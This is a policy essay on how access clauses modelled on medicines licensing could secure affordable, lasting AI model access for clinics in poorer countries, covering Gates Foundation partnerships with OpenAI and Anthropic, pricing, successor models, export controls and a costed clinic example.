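The Gates Foundation requires the companies it works with to offer what they develop to poorer countries without any markup, according to the Associated Press. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, told the news agency that it looks for open-source and interoperable tools "wherever possible". In the foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), Suzman explains that it is acting because a handful of wealthy countries have most of the data, infrastructure and funding behind AI, so the same people as always benefit first. The foundation has committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026).

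In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a joint commitment of $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. They aim to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics in sub-Saharan Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, including the value of the technology. Bill Gates justified the project by pointing to the region's shortage of nearly 6 million health workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*). Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number, and at the current pace would need 180 years to close the gap.

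John Halamka, president of the Mayo Clinic Platform, told the Associated Press that such projects need to let local authorities develop and fine-tune the model for their own population. Rwanda would have the most freedom to do this if it held the model weights, because with API access it could do only what OpenAI allowed. Neither news report specifies which kind of access the clinics will get.

The agreement with Anthropic, announced in May 2026, is larger, at $200 million over four years. According to Quartz (2026), the foundation contributes grant money, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic contributes usage credits for its model, Claude, and help from its technical staff. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. The rest covers education and economic mobility, including smallholder farming, and some of the programmes are in the US. Anthropic says the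 purpose is to extend AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not".

It is unclear what the foundation's no-markup rule would mean for these agreements. A company that built an advice tool for nurses on Claude or an OpenAI model could supply the tool at cost, but that cost would include whatever the AI developer charges for the model. "What they develop" most naturally means the tool, since the model existed before the project. The Gates humanitarian licence deals with this problem for medicines by covering essential background technology as well as project results. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the two news reports on Horizon1000 mention such a licence.

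### Credits and public goods

Usage credits pay for a limited amount of use. Once a clinic has spent them, it must pay the provider's price, find another donor or switch models. Anthropic offers non-profit and educational organisations a discount, but its announcement sets no price for programmes that continue after the four years. The announcement also gives a single total for cash, credits and technical support, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $200 million is credits.

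Datasets and benchmarks (standard tests of model performance) can outlast the funding. Anthropic plans to release datasets on local crops, benchmarks for farming and education, and knowledge graphs, which map how pieces of information are related. The agreement also supports work on African languages, and Dastin reported for Reuters that the resulting data would be public so that it could improve models across the industry.

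Public benchmarks also make it easier to leave a provider. Before its credits expire, a health ministry could test whether a cheaper open-weight model is good enough. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, said the focus on public goods came partly from governments' and partners' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty", according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Forms $200 Million Partnership With the Gates Foundation*. Anthropic also intends to improve Claude for farming, but people will need access to Claude to use those improvements.

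In September 2026, a much larger group took up the language problem in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and many African and Indian organisations. They aim for an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI handles badly to be able to use it in their own language and voice within five years. They plan to build shared data under open licences, set benchmarks, and turn the data into models and applications that any developer can use.

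In *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*, Pollard (2026) reports the Gates Foundation's warning that if a pregnant Malawian woman says her water has broken, a model could translate this as "thrown away water". An Anthropic executive acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages.

But the commitment is loose. It would open only "non-proprietary data", so companies could keep their own data closed. It sets no price for the finished models, so a farmer might be unable to afford one that understands the local language. Pollard reports that the coalition's 60 partners had not settled how to govern it when the foundation announced it, though a secretariat was to track what each had promised. The commitment also includes both open licences and respect for consent and data sovereignty, which can conflict because a community that releases recordings under a fully open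 licence gives up control over who uses them.

The Clinton Health Access Initiative, the Agency Fund and Endless Network launched the AI Commons for Global Health in July 2026 to provide resources for people who build and buy health tools. According to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026), most health AI relies on data from rich countries, so a developer in Ghana or Mozambique often has to start from scratch. One working group is producing a free design for tools that help clinicians make decisions, and another is producing ways to test whether a tool works locally. A third is setting up a data marketplace based on "fair value exchange", so developers may have to pay for data, which could bring income to those who supply it. The fourth is writing guidance for governments that buy AI. That guidance could include access terms, since a government can ask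 for price and continuity commitments even if no funder has.

The table below applies the six questions from the previous section to the published terms.

| | Horizon1000 | Gates–Anthropic agreement | Language commitment | AI Commons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | Gates Foundation and Anthropic | Signatories, by a statement of intent | Nobody, beyond the founders' stated plans |
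| What is covered? | Funding, technology and support for clinics | Grants, Claude credits and support; some datasets and benchmarks | Language data, benchmarks, models and applications | Data marketplace, tool design, tests and buying guidance |
| Who benefits? | 1,000 clinics and their communities, starting in Rwanda | Programmes in poorer countries and the US; anyone who can use the public goods | 3.4 billion speakers of poorly served languages | Developers, governments and patients in low- and middle-income countries |
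| At what price? | No markup, if the foundation's general rule applies | Credits cover some use; later price not given | Open licences for shared data; no price for models | Tool design free; data at "fair value" |
| For how long? | Until 2028 | Four years; released data can remain in use | Five-year goal | No end date given |
| Who can enforce it? | Presumably the two parties | Presumably the two parties | No enforcement; secretariat tracks promises | No enforcement described |

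None of the four proposals and agreements explicitly gives clinics, patients or governments in poorer countries a right to demand access. A generic drug maker can invoke the equitable access licence just by giving notice, but a Rwandan clinic has no comparable way to keep using a model after 2028.

### Medicines found with the models

The Anthropic agreement could also lead to the kind of problem that equitable access licensing was meant to solve. Scientists will use Claude to screen possible polio vaccines on a computer before pre-clinical development. They will also look for treatments for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. HPV kills about 350,000 people a year, 90 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries, so a treatment priced for rich countries would not reach most of the people who need it.

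Anthropic's announcement contains no terms on who will own a promising compound, how the owner will license it or what the resulting medicine will cost. The foundation's usual grant conditions may cover these points. If a research centre does the work under a Gates grant, Global Access should apply to the results, and the foundation could require a humanitarian licence. If the centre receives only Claude credits, access depends on the conditions attached to those credits.

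Companies already settle ownership and licensing rights in commercial deals. WIPO describes a contract under which BenevolentAI and the drug company AstraZeneca jointly own the drug targets they find, and AstraZeneca has exclusive licensing rights in agreed disease areas. A funder or AI developer could add access terms when such a contract is agreed, before anyone knows whether the search will produce a medicine.

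## Writing an access clause for an AI model

Much of a medicines licence does not fit an AI model. A medicines licence mostly gives permission to make a drug, which a competent factory can do without further help. An AI model is either a file that its owner keeps secret or a service that its owner runs every day, and a newer version usually replaces it within months.

### Who can demand the clause

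Universities could set terms for medicines because they owned patents that companies wanted. Companies build the most capable AI models themselves, so an access clause has to come from someone else with something to offer: a funder with a grant, a public buyer such as a health ministry, or a government that provides time on public supercomputers.

None of these has much leverage over a large developer, which can turn down a customer who asks for too much. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for about 88 percent of US companies' API use in working products, so a ministry that rejects one has few alternatives. Kapczynski and colleagues advised universities in a similar position to adopt the same terms together, and ministries could do the same. With so few providers, a handful of contracts would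 cover much of the market.

The countries that most need access have little computing time to bargain with. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and that Africa and Latin America together have 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Richer governments would have to set the access condition on these countries' behalf.

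Universities still own the smaller models and datasets that their researchers create. A technology transfer office can handle a model that reads X-rays much as it handles a new compound, and an equitable access licence could cover the model with modest changes.

### What the provider hands over

A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. An AI developer may also publish its methods, but anyone who wanted the same model would have to get the same data and repeat the training at great expense.

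WIPO considers secrecy better protection than patents for companies whose advantage lies in their data. One example it gives is CytoReason, whose customers send questions through an API and never see the model. If they ran the software themselves, they might be able to reverse engineer it.

The clause should therefore list what the provider must supply. If the provider supplies the weights, the list should include the software and instructions for running them. If it supplies API access, the clinic needs an agreed volume of use, permission to adapt the model, and the right to take its own data and test results to another provider.

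Developers will object that the weights are their most valuable asset and that one careless recipient could leak them. This objection is strong for a company's best model but weaker for one it is about to retire. Software contracts sometimes use escrow, in which a neutral party holds a copy and releases it if the supplier goes out of business or stops the service. Escrow could work for a small clinical model. For a frontier model, the neutral party would need very good security, and the clinics would still need expensive hardware to run it.

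### Price

Waiving royalties helps less with an AI model than with a medicine, because someone has to pay for computing every time a nurse asks the model a question. The access clause therefore needs to state a price or a way to calculate one.

A price in dollars can go out of date quickly. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic used to charge $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for its small model, Haiku 4.5. The next version, Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Anthropic's current price list. A clause that had promised clinics half price, fixed at $0.50 and $2.50, would now set a ceiling five times higher than the public price. A percentage avoids this. Possible wording:

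> The Provider will charge Covered Users no more than [x] percent of its lowest public price for the Model at the time of use.

A provider may reasonably refuse an unlimited discount, because its cost grows with every request. The parties can cap the volume of discounted use and review the cap each year. They should also rule out slower service for discounted users. Otherwise, a provider short of computing power could honor the discount but make clinics wait.

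The price per token is also an incomplete measure of what a model costs to use. Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, advises health ministries to pay for reliable, completed work and to measure the cost per successful task. A cheap model that misunderstands the local language may cost more if nurses have to repeat their questions and correct its answers.

### Successor models

A medicine stays the same molecule for as long as its patent lasts, but AI models change quickly. Anthropic's *Pricing* once listed Fable 5, which was on sale in June 2026, as the company's leading generally available model. By early December the company had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so a clause that named Fable 5 would have covered an outdated product within six months.

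The equitable access licence dealt with a similar problem by including rights that the company acquired later. For a model, the wording could be:

> "Model" includes any later model that the Provider offers for substantially the same uses, until [date].

Developers will worry that this gives away products they have not yet invented, some of which may cost far more to run. The end date limits the commitment, and so does the phrase "substantially the same uses". For example, a clinic with a right to a model for advising nurses would not gain a right to one that designs drugs.

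Clinics need protection from upgrades too. A new version may be better on average but worse in Kinyarwanda, or it may stop following the national treatment guidelines. The provider should keep the old version running long enough for the ministry to test the new one, perhaps for a year.

### Safety and the right to withdraw a model

The Gates humanitarian licence is irrevocable and sublicensable so that a grantee cannot cut off the manufacturer. The same terms could stop a developer from withdrawing a model after discovering that it helps people attack computer networks. If the foundation had passed the weights to others, nobody could recall them the way regulators recall a dangerous drug. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove the safeguards from downloaded weights.

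Offering the model through an API on access terms avoids most of this, because the provider can watch for misuse and switch the model off. But monitoring can compromise patient privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. For a clinic, this could mean leaving patients' details on a foreign company's computers for a month, which local privacy law might forbid. The drafter would have to settle this before promising the clinic that model.

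The drafter can make the duty to provide a service irrevocable while allowing the provider to withdraw a particular model:

> The Provider may suspend a Model for a documented safety reason if it also suspends the Model for comparable paying customers. The Provider will supply the closest safe substitute at the same price or less.

The condition about paying customers matters because "safety" could otherwise become a convenient reason to drop users who bring in little money.

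Withholding a model's weights reduces risk less if people can already download similar models. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, releasing the weights of a year-old model would add fairly little danger, at least from cyberattacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. An access clause could follow that approach by providing API access at once and the weights later if the model passes agreed safety tests. The tests would have to be good, because the developer couldn't take the weights back after releasing them.

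### Limits that governments set

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

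The US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic considered the finding minor and said other public models could do the same things. The government lifted the export controls, and global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 was at first available again only to US organisations.

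No access licence could have prevented this, since a contract cannot oblige a company to break the law. It can still set out what each party must do next. The June order allowed exports under a government licence, so a clause could require the provider to apply for one on behalf of health services. It could also require the provider to move clinics to a model the order does not affect. Anthropic's other models kept working, and a clinic whose software could switch to one of them might have lost very little.

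A longer restriction would be harder to manage. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the week of the order, leaders at the G7 summit discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading US models, while China promoted a global AI cooperation organisation and offered cheap or free models. A country that the US government did not count as a trusted partner could lose access to future models, whatever the provider had promised. An open-weight model that the clinics have already downloaded and tested is probably the best protection against this.

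### Illustration: a clinic assistant

Suppose a non-profit wins a Gates Foundation grant to build an assistant for nurses in 1,000 clinics. A nurse describes the patient, and the assistant suggests questions to ask and possible diagnoses. The non-profit writes the software, but each request goes through an API to a model owned by an AI company. The grant includes the standard humanitarian licence.

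The licence covers the assistant's software and data because the project produced them. The assistant also needs the model, but the model is background technology, which the Gates Foundation's licence covers only if the grantee controls it or has the right to sublicense it. An ordinary API customer has no such control or right. The foundation could give the software to another operator, but that operator would need its own contract with the AI company.

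Now suppose the non-profit uses an open-weight model instead, under a licence that permits sublicensing.

| Part of the assistant | With the company's model, by API | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Software and instructions | Licence applies | Licence applies |
| Project data and tests | Licence applies | Licence applies |
| Original model | Licence does not apply, because the grantee cannot sublicense it | Licence applies, and the grantee can hand over a copy |
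| Version adapted during the project | Licence arguably applies, but the company holds the weights | Licence applies, and the grantee can hand over a copy |
| Computing power | Someone must pay the provider | Someone must rent or buy it |

If the AI company itself took the grant, however, the standard text would give the foundation a permanent right to copy the model and pass it on, because the company owns the model. A frontier developer would be unlikely to sign that. A funder therefore needs separate wording for models in both cases, since the standard text gives it too few rights when the grantee is a customer and probably too many when the grantee is the developer.

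The computing bill is easier to estimate. If each clinic handles 40 consultations a day, 250 days a year, the assistant handles 10 million consultations a year. At 4,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per consultation, that comes to 40 billion input and 10 billion output tokens. The table uses Anthropic's current public prices, without discounts.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Yearly cost | Per clinic |
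|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $720,000 | $720 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $360,000 | $360 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $180,000 | $180 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $9,000 | $9 |

Real bills could be higher, because a consultation may take several exchanges and many African languages use more tokens than English for the same text. They could also be lower, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens for reusing such text. If 3,000 of the 4,000 input tokens were the same treatment guidelines every time, the Fable bill would fall to about $486,000, plus a charge for storing the guidelines. A clause that sets a discount should specify whether the discount also applies to the rates for reused text.

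An open-weight model has no licence fee, but it would save money only if hardware, electricity and staff cost less than the API. Together they would have to cost less than $9,000 a year, or about $1 an hour around the clock, to be cheaper than Haiku 5.5, and less than $82 an hour to be cheaper than Fable 5.2. At these volumes, the main reason to choose open weights over a small hosted model would be control rather than price.

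### Whether open models make a clause unnecessary

In November 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence advised that countries can develop AI capacity without frontier models. They can adapt open-weight models or build narrower systems for particular tasks, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel thinks countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented computing and carefully chosen local data. If so, a ministry could get what it needs without going to a frontier developer.

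Some developers already work this way. The Atlantic Council reports that Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan start-up, adapted Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) argues for models that run on a worker's phone, where a directive from Washington cannot turn them off. Vota published this while Fable 5 was still offline.

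For the clinic assistant, the panel's advice looks sound. A ministry should test an open or small model before negotiating over a large one. But this option depends on companies continuing to publish good models, though they have no obligation to. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are currently Chinese, so a country that avoids dependence on American providers may come to rely on Chinese developers for its next upgrade. Many countries would also have to rent computing power from abroad because, as Sadki points out, they can download a model but not the data centre to run it.

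Starting from an open model also does not guarantee that others can use the adapted version. If a company takes public money to turn an open model into a good Swahili clinical assistant, it may be able to keep the assistant and its data to itself. The panel found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value of any layer and currently attract the least investment. A funder that relies on open models therefore still needs an access clause for the data and the adapted model, which is easier to negotiate than one for a frontier model.

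### Whether companies will reach poorer countries anyway

Qure.ai, an Indian company whose software reads chest X-rays, is the best example of a company that did. WIPO reports that its tuberculosis screening alone analyses up to 10 million X-rays a year. It built the software for places with poor equipment, few radiologists and a lot of tuberculosis, and its image collections include patients who are underrepresented in Western training data. The company has raised about $125 million from investors and grew by serving poorer countries.

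Qure.ai may have had access obligations too, because the Gates Foundation, which helped to fund it, normally attaches Global Access conditions to its grants. WIPO does not report the terms. The company also sells a specialised product to public health programmes that have budgets for it, whereas a developer of general models earns most of its money elsewhere. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found no leading AI developer that charged less in poorer countries. Qure.ai's success is a good reason to ask nothing of similar companies, or only continuity and fair prices, but it is weak evidence of what a frontier developer will do.

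### What else keeps clinics from using AI

Kapur and Rosenberg's *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a report for the US think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It finds that adoption depends more on how well AI fits real-world systems than on the model's capability or benchmark scores. Gaps in adoption tend to compound for people who are already excluded, particularly women.

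The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also attributes gaps in AI readiness to weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions, and recommends affordable "small AI" for specific tasks. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries, according to eTrade for all.

This evidence weakens the case for a clause that covers only price. In the illustration, even the most expensive model costs $720 per clinic a year, while the Horizon1000 budget comes to $50,000 per clinic. But studies of adoption mostly cover projects that got started, so they are less likely to include people who gave up because they could not get a model on workable terms. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, which catalogued 60 possible barriers with the help of 13 expert interviews, acknowledges survivorship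 bias in its sample.

The obligations most likely to help the clinics are therefore to provide a version that works offline, test it in local languages, and train the staff who will use it. If Sonnet 5.5 passed the same clinical tests as Fable 5.2, switching to it would save $540,000 a year, or $540 per clinic, which could help pay for internet connections and training.
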